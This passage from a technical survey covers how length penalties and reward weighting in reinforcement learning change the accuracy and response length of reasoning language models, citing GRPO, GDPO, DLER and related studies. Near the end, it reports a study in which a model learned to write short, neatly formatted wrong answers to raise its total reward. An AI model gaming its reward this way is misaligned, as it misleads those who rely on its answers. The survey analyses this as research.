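| 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

On MATH-500, the accuracy lost per token saved rises quickly as the length penalty gets stronger. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points per 1,000 tokens saved. The loss rises to 4.5 points per 1,000 tokens between 0.1 and 0.2, and to 19 points between 0.2 and 0.4. All five trained policies are on the frontier, but few users would want the one with the strongest penalty.

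The AIME results are less orderly. The policy with a weight of 0.4 produces longer responses than the one with 0.2 and is less accurate, and only the policies with weights of 0.05 and 0.2 are on the frontier. Some of this is probably chance. The test has 30 problems and each policy answered each one 10 times, so a gap of two percentage points is a difference of six responses out of 300.

Training with a penalty weight of 0.1 reduces response length on MATH-500 by 30%, but more than half of that reduction also occurs when the weight is zero. Arora and Zanette suggest that responses may get shorter without a penalty because the original models had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the training questions were too easy. On GSM8K, however, training without a penalty lengthened the smaller model's responses from 676 to 1,283 tokens and raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 85.8%.

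The heaviest penalty may have reduced accuracy more than necessary. Arora and Zanette observed that a weight of 0.4 shortened responses very rapidly, and they think the model had no time to adapt. A longer or gentler training run might therefore lose less accuracy at the same length. They had also removed a standard step from the training algorithm, dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, because it can cancel out the penalty weight when every response is correct. When they put it back, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

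### When a moderate penalty gives the best accuracy

In longer training runs, a moderate penalty can produce a more accurate policy than no penalty. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained the smaller of Arora and Zanette's two models (1.5 billion parameters), Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Within each comparison, every policy trained on the same questions for the same number of steps, between 180 and 480, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens.

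On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they ran two versions of training without a penalty and three methods of controlling length. The first method was Arora and Zanette's reward. The second, ALP, multiplies the penalty by the model's current success rate on the question, so it penalizes long responses more on questions the model usually answers correctly. The third, DRPO, leaves the reward unchanged and gives shorter correct responses more influence on each update. On the two Qwen models, they compared only ALP and training without a penalty. They also tried GFPO, which trains on only the shortest of the sampled responses, but responses were longer with it than without it.

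In most comparisons, accuracy rose with actual response length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The 1.5-billion-parameter model followed this pattern on all four mathematics benchmarks and, after separate training on programming problems, on two programming benchmarks. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. Its best ALP policy scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the policy without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

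This pattern has exceptions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the policy without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised policy. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models. It rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. Nohara and colleagues think accuracy on those problems may not have peaked even with the policies that wrote the most.

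They checked two other explanations for the decline in accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Policies that write less process fewer tokens in a given number of steps, so they might have trained less. But heavily penalised policies still did worse when every policy had 576 hours of processor time. Long responses might also have failed because they hit the 32,000-token limit in testing, but the decline remained when the limit was 64,000. It is still unclear how much two identical training runs would differ. One ALP run failed partway through, and the reported result comes from a second attempt with the same settings.

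A different penalty gives a similar result. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as the response grows:

R = C / (1 + w × L / L̄)

Here L̄ is the average length of all sampled responses to the question. With w = 0.33, a correct response of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. Their sweep on the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave these accuracies and lengths:

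| Penalty weight | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6%, 13,054 | 85.6%, 7,138 |
| 0.1 | 43.2%, 10,759 | 88.2%, 3,419 |
| 0.2 | 45.1%, 10,174 | 88.9%, 2,838 |
| 0.33 | 45.2%, 8,381 | 89.3%, 2,214 |
| 0.5 | 40.5%, 7,923 | 87.1%, 1,705 |
| 1.0 | 34.9%, 6,316 | 83.0%, 848 |

The policy with a length-penalty weight of 0.33 dominates every policy with a lighter penalty on both tests. Li and colleagues chose this weight with a rule that uses rewards from early in training, so they are less likely to have picked whichever policy happened to score best. They attribute the gain to shorter responses concentrating the learning signal on the steps that mattered, instead of spreading it over many tokens that contributed little.

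### Mode accuracy and sample accuracy

Nohara and colleagues give another reason why accuracy falls at long lengths. It builds on *Does Thinking More always Help?*, which studied a single model that the software forced to keep thinking. In one of its experiments, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average number of thinking tokens grew from 385 to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The paper explains this with a simple model in which answers scatter around a centre, some distance d from the right answer. The expected reward is proportional to:

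(1 / √V) × e^(−d² / 2V)

V is the variance of the answers plus a constant that sets how close an answer must be to earn a reward. If d is 2, the expression equals 0.14 at V = 1, 0.30 at V = 4 and 0.22 at V = 16. It always peaks at V = d². A little scatter helps because some answers land near the right one, but with too much scatter most answers miss. This is only an analogy for mathematics problems, where an answer that is numerically close is still wrong.

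The analogy also keeps the centre fixed, whereas training can move it, so Nohara and colleagues measured the centre and the scatter separately. They sampled 16 or 64 responses per question and grouped those with the same answer or, for code, programs that gave the same outputs. The largest group is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of questions on which the mode is correct, and mode leakage is the average share of responses outside the mode. Sample accuracy, the ordinary measure, is the share of single responses that are correct.

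Suppose three policies each answer four questions 10 times. The table shows how many responses are correct. Where a wrong answer is more common than the right one, the wrong answer's count is in brackets.

| Policy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Sample accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 7 | 3 (5) | 1 (5) | 50% | 50% | 35% |
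| Medium | 10 | 10 | 7 | 2 (8) | 72.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Long | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5% |

The long policy is less reliable than the medium one on the first three questions, but its most common answer is right on all four. The 37.5-point gap between its two accuracies comes entirely from wrong responses to questions where the most common answer is right. On questions where the most common answer is wrong, any correct responses narrow the gap, as the medium policy's two correct responses to question 4 do.

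The real policies behaved much like this. Mode accuracy kept rising with length in most settings where sample accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Mode leakage was usually lowest near the length with the best sample accuracy and higher on either side. At short lengths, the model's responses had not converged on one answer, while at long lengths its most common answer was more often right but more of its responses differed from it. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, however, leakage rose with length throughout. These measurements don't explain why longer reasoning makes a model give its most common answer less often.

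### Choosing a policy for majority voting

Some users generate several responses to each question and take the most common answer, which is called majority voting or self-consistency. As the number of votes grows, the accuracy of the voted answer approaches mode accuracy. In the invented example, the medium policy is the better choice for one response per question, but the long policy is better for many votes. A developer who plans to use voting should therefore measure mode accuracy before choosing a penalty weight, because scoring only single responses may lead them to choose a weight that is too heavy.

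With few votes, sample accuracy still matters. Suppose each response to a question has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving a single wrong answer. The majority is right 65% of the time with 3 votes, 73% with 9 and 85% with 25. If the chances are reversed, taking a majority of 25 votes reduces the success rate from 40% to 15%. Shorter responses also allow more votes within the same token budget. Nine responses of 12,000 tokens use as many tokens as 18 responses from a policy that averages 6,000.

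Agreement among responses is also a poor guide to whether the mode is right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. It cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1's answers on GPQA Diamond were wrong 48% of the time when agreement was above 80%. Nohara and colleagues did not test science questions, so a developer cannot assume that mode accuracy will keep rising with length on such questions.

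If a program can check the answers, the user needs only one correct response and does not have to take a vote among the responses. *DeepCompress* (2025) found that shorter responses were more accurate on a single attempt, but that longer ones caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. A strong length penalty could therefore remove some of the variety that makes repeated attempts useful.

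### Repairing the training algorithm

All of these sweeps measure a penalty together with an optimiser, the algorithm that uses rewards to update the model. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that the optimiser caused much of the accuracy loss in earlier methods. To test this, the NVIDIA-led team used the simplest length penalty they could. A response earned 1 if it was correct and at most 4,000 tokens long, and 0 otherwise. They then made three changes to GRPO, the group-based procedure that trained DeepSeek-R1.

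A strict length limit makes the rewards noisier because the software cuts off many otherwise correct responses, which then earn zero. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards within its own small group. If only 1 of 16 responses earns a reward, that response has an advantage of 3.9, even if it succeeded by luck. Liu and colleagues still subtract the group's average, but they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 questions, because that value is far more stable. On the 2024 AIME, this raised accuracy by about three points at roughly the same length.

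The second change concerns clipping, a rule that stops a token from influencing an update once its probability has changed too much. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but these included many words that begin a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", so the model became less and less likely to explore. Liu and colleagues raised the limit on probability increases from 20% to 28%, which kept more of these words in the updates.

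The third is to replace questions on which all 16 responses earn the same reward. At the start of training, all 16 earned zero on about half of the questions, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40%. Without this filter, the model settled at about 2,000 tokens per response, although it was allowed 4,000. With the filter, responses first became shorter and then grew again to use more of the limit.

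The resulting policies produce much shorter responses than the original models. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, the same one Arora and Zanette used. The third column shows Laser-DE, an earlier policy trained on the same questions with a more elaborate length reward.

| Test | Original | Laser-DE | DLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6%, 3,999 | 93.5%, 1,759 | 94.2%, 1,634 |
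| AIME 2024 | 55.4%, 13,241 | 55.2%, 5,691 | 55.6%, 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9%, 7,461 | 82.8%, 3,262 | 84.4%, 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8%, 5,199 | 50.2%, 1,884 | 53.9%, 2,058 |
| Olympiad Bench | 58.2%, 8,837 | 57.9%, 3,451 | 60.5%, 2,592 |

DLER reduced the average length across the five tests by 69%, from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reduced length by 77%, and accuracy again rose on every test.

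Li and colleagues later tested the released 7-billion-parameter policy and got a less favourable result on the hardest problems. It scored 49.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 52.4% for the original model, and 35.6% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 39.4%. It still beat the original on two easier tests. The large reduction in length is well supported, since both teams measured about 3,200 to 3,300 tokens on the 2024 AIME. The evidence that accuracy does not fall is weaker, and it concerns single responses. When Liu and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per AIME problem, the original model solved 83.3% of the problems at least once, while the DLER policy solved 75.2%.

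### Does the penalty move the frontier?

Liu and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with their repaired optimiser and several penalties. Besides the simple cutoff, they tried one that varies smoothly with the distance from a target length, and two from earlier papers, L1-Max and Laser. On MATH, the 2024 AIME and Olympiad Bench, every point on the frontier came from a policy trained with the new recipe. Changing the penalty moved the model along that frontier, making responses either shorter or more accurate, but not both. With the new recipe, the Laser reward also produced higher accuracy than in the models its inventors had released, at a similar or shorter length.

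This matters when comparing reward weightings. For example, two rewards, A and B, might both produce responses of about 3,000 tokens. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Reward | Old optimiser | Repaired optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 76% | 80% |

A researcher who tests both rewards with the old optimiser will conclude that B adds 6 points over A. One who trains B with the repaired optimiser and compares it with a published model trained on A will report a gain of 10. Both differences are real, but A and B perform equally well with a good optimiser. Separating the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser requires training every reward with every optimiser.

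Li and colleagues retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's reward for 800 steps, using penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.2. With the smaller weight, responses on MATH-500 averaged 1,349 tokens and accuracy was 76.0%. With a weight 20 times larger, responses were only slightly shorter, at 1,265 tokens, but accuracy was 60.5%. Training without a penalty gave 87.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to the reward, which they say reacts too strongly to small differences in length on easy questions. But they also state that all their experiments used standard GRPO advantages, which include the division that Arora and Zanette had removed because it made accuracy collapse. The poor results may therefore come from the reward, the optimiser or the combination.

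Other papers point to further causes. *ExpThink* (2026) reports that, with the same reward, switching from its own way of scaling advantages to GRPO's made responses 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and left accuracy about the same. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that a short maximum length in training may itself teach a model to write less, so it is unclear how much of the shortening in earlier work came from length rewards. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adopts a cutoff reward like DLER's and changes only the training objective, to isolate the effect of the optimiser.

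The training questions matter too. When Liu and colleagues applied their recipe to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, a stronger model with 8 billion parameters, length fell by 55%, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME dropped from 66.4% to 63.5%. They suspected that the public training questions were too easy for this model. They recovered the lost accuracy without more training by taking the largest quarter of the changes in the model's weights, scaling them down to 70%, and adding them to the original weights. The merged model scored 66.7% with about half the original's tokens.

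It is too early to conclude that the choice of penalty never moves the frontier. Li and colleagues claim that their multiplicative penalty moves it. Their 7-billion-parameter policy scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME with 7,923 tokens, while training without a penalty gave 57.1% with 11,079. In their tests, DLER's policy used only 3,272 tokens on the same problems but was over 10 points less accurate, so neither policy is both more accurate and shorter. Nobody has published a comparison that trains both penalties with both optimisers. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from one model and a handful of points on each mathematics test, which is too little to show that different penalties produce the same frontier.

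### Larger models

Almost all of these sweeps used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most tested only mathematics. Training a large model once for each penalty weight is very expensive, so public evidence at that scale is limited. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) offers one comparison. DeepSeek trained the standard version with stricter token constraints to reduce cost and delay, and relaxed them for a second version, Speciale.

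| Test | Standard version | Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 | 96.0%, 23,000 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5%, 19,000 | 99.2%, 27,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3%, 27,000 | 84.5%, 45,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3%, 16,000 | 88.7%, 27,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4%, 7,000 | 85.7%, 16,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1%, 21,000 | 30.6%, 35,000 |

Speciale was more accurate on every test, gaining between 0.3 and 0.8 points per additional 1,000 tokens. These results don't show the decline that Nohara and colleagues saw in small models, but accuracy could still peak between or beyond the two policies tested. The length constraint was not the only difference between the versions, because DeepSeek also added techniques for mathematical proofs to Speciale's training.

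## Does a reward weight produce the priority it stands for?

A reward weight often does not produce the priority it stands for. Common training algorithms rescale rewards before using them, so a weight of 0.25 can have the same effect as a weight of 1. A weight also sets how much accuracy can be traded for a given reduction in length, so it cannot express a strict priority or a minimum accuracy. Two reward rules with the same weight can therefore lead to policies with very different accuracy and length.

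### How normalisation can erase a weight

*GDPO* (Liu et al., NVIDIA, January 2026) examines the first problem. When there are several rewards, GRPO usually adds them up for each response and then normalises the totals within the group. The paper's example has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose one reward is for a correct answer and the other is for staying within a length limit. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. They are the same if the second response earns both rewards, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap.

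GDPO normalises each reward separately, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results. In the second case, the better response gets 0.71 for correctness and 0.71 for brevity, for a total of 1.41. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which keeps their relative sizes.

The table shows the second response's advantage before that last step. The first response's advantage is the same size but has the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues give the example for equal weights, and the columns for a length weight of 0.25 use the same formulas.

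| First response | Second response | GRPO, weight 1 | GRPO, weight 0.25 | GDPO, weight 1 | GDPO, weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | Correct, long | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, long | Correct, short | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Correct, long | Correct, short | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Wrong, short | Correct, long | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.53 |

With GRPO, cutting the length weight to a quarter changes only the last row. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Larger groups keep more information, but *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising still gives many combinations of rewards the same advantages.

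When every response is correct, dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels out the length weight, as *APR* (2026) also notes. Arora and Zanette stopped dividing by it for this reason. If all 16 responses are correct and 8 are short, GRPO gives the short ones an advantage of about 1 and the long ones about −1, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. GDPO multiplies those advantages by the weight.

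GDPO does not distinguish every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues say that it gives non-zero advantages when three responses each earn a total of 1 in different ways. But with two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards, each of these responses must earn one reward and miss the other, so its two normalised values cancel and its advantage is zero. The last row of the table shows this for two responses.

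Leaving out the division is a simpler remedy, but it failed when Liu and colleagues tried it on a different task, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in a set format. Over five training runs, the share of correctly formatted responses averaged 80.7% with GDPO, 76.3% with GRPO and 0% with GRPO without the division.

They then trained three models on mathematics for 500 steps, using much of their earlier DLER recipe. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, followed by the share of overlong responses (over 4,000 tokens).

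| Model | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Across these models and five mathematics tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10. This is good evidence that GDPO handles the two rewards better, but both methods lowered accuracy on the AIME. In training, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more fully with GDPO than with GRPO.

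### Lowering the length weight

The obvious way to prioritize correctness over brevity is to lower the length weight. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with four length weights, keeping the correctness weight at 1. The table again shows AIME accuracy and the share of overlong responses.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% |
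| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% |

Halving the weight hardly changed the share of overlong responses. Even at a weight of 0.25, fewer than 5% were overlong, compared with 85.6% for the original model. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to pursue the easier reward unless the harder one has a large enough extra weight to make up for the difference in difficulty.

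There is also a simpler explanation, which is that all four weights are very high. Suppose a short response to some question is correct with probability p and a long one with probability q. The short response earns p + w on average, and the long one earns q. Writing more pays only if

q − p > w

At a length weight of 1, an overlong response can never earn a higher expected reward than one within the limit. At 0.5, the longer response must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. Probably few questions offer gains that large. Normalisation changes the exact thresholds, but the AIME results suggest that the weight would have to be much lower for accuracy to outweigh length. The original model is 2.3 points more accurate than the GDPO policy trained with a weight of 1, but its share of overlong responses is 85.4 points higher. It would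 earn a higher average reward on these problems only if the length weight were below 2.3 / 85.4, or about 0.03.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues next switched to the conditioned length reward. A short response now earns p × (1 + w) on average, so writing more pays if

q − p > w × p

On a hard question where short responses succeed 10% of the time, a conditioned weight of 1 requires longer responses to raise accuracy by only 10 points, the same gain an ordinary weight of 0.1 would require. On a question where short responses succeed 90% of the time, it requires a gain of 90 points, which is impossible because accuracy can rise by only 10. The conditioned reward therefore discourages length much less on hard questions, but still strongly on easy ones.

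The AIME results fit this. When Liu and colleagues switched to the conditioned reward, using GDPO with a weight of 1, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, a much easier test, accuracy stayed at 93.9% and the overlong share rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%.

The conditioned policy clearly improves on the original model, since it is more accurate and has fewer overlong responses on all five tests. Whether the conditioned reward is better than the ordinary one is less clear. On the AIME, it gained 4.6 points of accuracy in exchange for 12.1 points more overlong responses, so neither policy dominates the other. To find out whether the frontier moved, one would need a policy trained with the ordinary reward that also had about 12% overlong responses. There is none, because the two GDPO sweeps do not overlap:

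| Length weight | Ordinary reward, GDPO | Conditioned reward, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4%, 1.5% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8%, 0.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7%, 3.9% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Liu and colleagues say that weights work more predictably with the conditioned reward. On the AIME, however, lowering that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 more than doubled the overlong share, and further cuts barely changed it. None of the lower weights improved accuracy on this test, although average accuracy over all five tests rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.2%. The overlong share is a crude measure of token use, because a response of 4,001 tokens counts the same as one of 30,000.

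### What a weight of 1 means after normalisation

Normalising rewards separately keeps the weights from cancelling, but it also changes their units. A weight now applies to each standard deviation of a reward within the group, instead of each unit of that reward. Suppose correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 in some group and a conciseness score has one of 0.03. With equal weights, GDPO counts a difference of 0.03 in conciseness as much as a difference of 0.5 in correctness, so a unit of conciseness weighs nearly 17 times as much as a unit of correctness.

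In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) report GDPO runs in which this seems to have happened. At the AI company Cohere, they trained a model with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The three rewards were correctness, reasoning quality as judged by another model, and a conciseness score that falls smoothly from 1 towards 0.5 as the response grows. They kept the weights for reasoning quality and conciseness at 1 and tried three weights for correctness. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a third mathematics competition.

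| Policy | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| GDPO, correctness weight 1 | 55.9% | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| GDPO, correctness weight 5 | 60.7% | 0.673 | 0.862 |
| GDPO, correctness weight 25 | 70.0% | 0.717 | 0.810 |

Training with equal reward weights shortened the average response from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens and lowered accuracy by 15 points. When correctness was weighted 25 times as heavily as the other rewards, training shortened the average response to 13,300 tokens, and accuracy still fell slightly.

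Each of the three trained policies scores lower than the starting model on the sum of rewards weighted as in its training. With equal weights, the three scores add up to 2.21 for the starting model and 2.08 for the policy trained with those weights. These scores come from test questions, so the sums may have risen on the training questions. But a developer who set all three weights to 1 because the rewards seemed equally valuable would have got a worse model by that measure.

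Conditioning the length reward does not remove this problem. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of GDPO training with a conditioned length reward and groups of eight responses. In the first group, all eight are correct, but one has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest and gets an advantage of −2.47. In the second group, four are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, and each wrong response gets −1.87. The correct response with a trivially lower length score is therefore penalized more than the wrong responses in the other group.

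Li and colleagues describe a similar effect in GRPO. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, a correct response that is longer than average may get a negative advantage, so training makes that response less likely. They choose their penalty weight so that a correct response of average length does not usually get a negative advantage.

### Weighted sums, strict priority and accuracy floors

Suppose a developer avoids all these problems and has to choose among three finished policies:

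| Policy | Accuracy | Realised length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2,000 |
| B | 76% | 5,000 |
| C | 84% | 8,000 |

A, B and C are all on the Pareto frontier. A weighted sum subtracts a fixed number of percentage points, λ, from accuracy for every 1,000 tokens. A scores 70 − 2λ, B scores 76 − 5λ and C scores 84 − 8λ. B beats A only if λ is below 2, and it beats C only if λ is above 2.67. No λ satisfies both conditions, so B never has the highest score. B comes closest at λ = 2.33, where it scores 64.3 and A and C both score 65.3.

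A strict order of priority selects C, because it is the most accurate. It would still select C if C were only 76.1% accurate and needed 80,000 tokens. Length would affect the choice only if two policies had exactly the same accuracy, which almost never happens.

Most people who say that accuracy comes first probably want something more moderate, such as the shortest policy that is accurate enough. With an accuracy floor of 74%, that policy is B, as it is with any floor above 70% and up to 76%. A floor can therefore select a policy that no weighted sum can, but the developer has to decide how much accuracy is enough, and a small change to a floor near 70% or 76% can change which policy is selected.

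### Mixing policies

One reply is that B is unnecessary. Randomly sending half of the questions to A and half to C averages 77% accuracy at 5,000 tokens, one percentage point better than B with the same number of tokens. Sending two-sevenths of the questions to C and the rest to A meets the 74% floor with about 3,700 tokens.

On a plot of accuracy against length, the mixtures of two policies form the straight line between them. All mixtures of A, B and C fill a triangle, called their convex hull. B lies below the line from A to C, so whatever the weights, either A or C has a higher weighted sum of accuracy and length than B.

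A language model chooses its tokens at random, so a single policy could in principle answer like A half the time and like C the other half. If training could produce every such policy, the attainable combinations of accuracy and length would form a convex set. Every point on the efficient edge of a convex set maximizes some weighted sum. The gap at B would then result from the small set of policies that the developer happened to train, not from a flaw in weighted sums.

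The reply is correct, but it helps less than it seems to. At λ = 2.33, A, C and all mixtures of the two have the same score, so maximizing the weighted sum doesn't single out any of them. A slightly higher λ selects A and a slightly lower one selects C, so a developer who wants 5,000 tokens could keep adjusting the weight and see the length jump between 2,000 and 8,000. A floor or a limit on average length does select one mixture. But mixtures meet their targets only on average, so they are little use to someone who needs every response to stay within 5,000 tokens.

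Mixing two policies partly answers the question about the conditioned reward. Suppose the original model handles about a tenth of the AIME problems and the GDPO policy with an ordinary length weight of 0.25 handles the rest. This mixture has 12.3% overlong responses, the same as the conditioned policy, and an accuracy of 54.8%. The conditioned policy scored 57.7%, so no mixture of the two matches it on both measures. However, its lead is only about 14 responses out of 480, and an ordinary length weight of 0.05 might also produce a policy that beats these mixtures.

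### Changing the weight during training

A developer can also build an accuracy floor into training. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, start from the simple reward C − w × L and update the penalty weight after every step:

new w = max(0, w + η × (accuracy − reference))

Here η sets how fast the weight changes, and the reference is the model's accuracy before training. The penalty grows while accuracy is above the reference and can shrink to zero while accuracy is below it. Su and Cardie started w at 0.001 per token and set η to 0.001, so if accuracy stays 10 points below the reference, the penalty disappears within 10 steps.

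The trained model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the reference was 62%. The penalty grew for about 50 steps, then fell to zero around step 100 and stayed near zero. By then the average response had shrunk from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000. On the test questions, the method more than halved response length and lowered accuracy by less than four points. With a fixed penalty, accuracy and length both collapsed after about 100 steps.

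The floor was not guaranteed to hold. When Su and Cardie lowered the reference to 50%, the penalty kept growing until about step 120, when it was too large to come down in time, and the model collapsed into very short, poor responses. With a reference of 70%, the penalty vanished within 10 steps and responses stayed fairly long. The results also do not show that an adaptive weight beats a well-chosen fixed one, because Su and Cardie compared their method with successive stages of training under a fixed penalty, not with a sweep of fixed weights.

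Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) adjust several weights at once in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. With equal weights for accuracy, format and length, their model learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five steps of GRPO training, while its accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%.

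The AMRP method gives more weight to a reward that is lower than the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. It calculates a factor for each of these conditions, multiplies the factors to get each reward's weight, and scales the weights so that they average 1. If accuracy averaged 0.2 and the other two rewards 0.9, the first factor alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.45 and the others 0.27 each, a ratio of about nine to one. The method favours whichever reward is behind, rather than accuracy in particular. If accuracy were high and the length reward low, it would increase the weight on length.

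The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over MATH-500, AMC and AIME problems. The length score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Weights for accuracy, format and length | Accuracy | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 56.4 |
| Fixed, 1:1:1 | 37.5% | 94.2 |
| Fixed, 2:1:1 | 45.9% | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 69.3 |

AMRP raised accuracy by 23 points over equal weights, but the length score fell by 25, so this too may be a move along the accuracy-length frontier. The heaviest fixed weighting Yuan and colleagues tried was two to one in favor of accuracy, while AMRP can easily reach nine to one. A fixed nine-to-one weighting might do as well as AMRP, but it might also do much worse, since even 25 to one was not enough to protect accuracy in Cohere's GDPO runs.

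### Putting correctness first within training

Two methods from 2026 replace the exchange rate with an explicit order of priorities. In LMOPD, Jang and colleagues first train specialist policies. The simplest version has two, one for correct and careful reasoning and one for conciseness. The student, which is the model they want to improve, then writes its own responses. Software checks each response for correctness, then reasoning quality, then conciseness, and the first check it fails determines which specialist corrects it. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards that specialist's. If a response passes every check, the student keeps its own probabilities as the target. A further step removes any part of a correction that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist.

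LMOPD beat the starting model on both accuracy (74.5%) and conciseness (0.798), and it was far more accurate than GDPO with equal weights. But the reasoning specialist alone scored almost the same, at 74.4% and 0.796. Jang and colleagues report that only 0.6% of responses involved a specialist of higher priority than the one giving the correction. Under the method's rules, the conciseness specialist therefore corrected only about that share of responses. They warn that strict priority can leave later goals with too few corrections in this way.

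A plain conditioned reward came close to LMOPD. It counted reasoning quality and conciseness, weighted equally, only on correct responses, and the resulting policy scored 73.4% and 0.799. Three training runs of LMOPD scored between 74.1% and 75.1%, so LMOPD's accuracy advantage is probably real but small.

Leng and colleagues keep the rewards and change how GDPO uses them. Their method, CONCUR, replaces the normalised length scores within each group with the closest set of scores that meets two conditions. A response with a higher correctness score may never get a lower length score, and responses with full marks for correctness must all get the same length score. The second condition prevents a difference of 0.01 in length from penalising a correct response so heavily.

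In mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, length therefore no longer separates one correct response from another. The length reward only adds to the advantage that correct responses have over wrong ones. A rival method, PAPO, also puts correctness first but still uses the second reward to rank the correct responses. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | GDPO | PAPO | CONCUR |
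|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.3% | 39.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.6% | 42.8% | 56.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 50.2% | 45.2% | 56.5% |

Two rules that both put correctness first thus differ by 10 to 14 points. Much of the difference probably comes from how strongly each one rewards short responses. For the smallest model, removing the length reward raised accuracy to 49.2%, slightly above CONCUR's, and CONCUR's length scores in mathematics fell during training. Leng and colleagues did not score length on the test questions, so their results don't show how many tokens the extra accuracy required.

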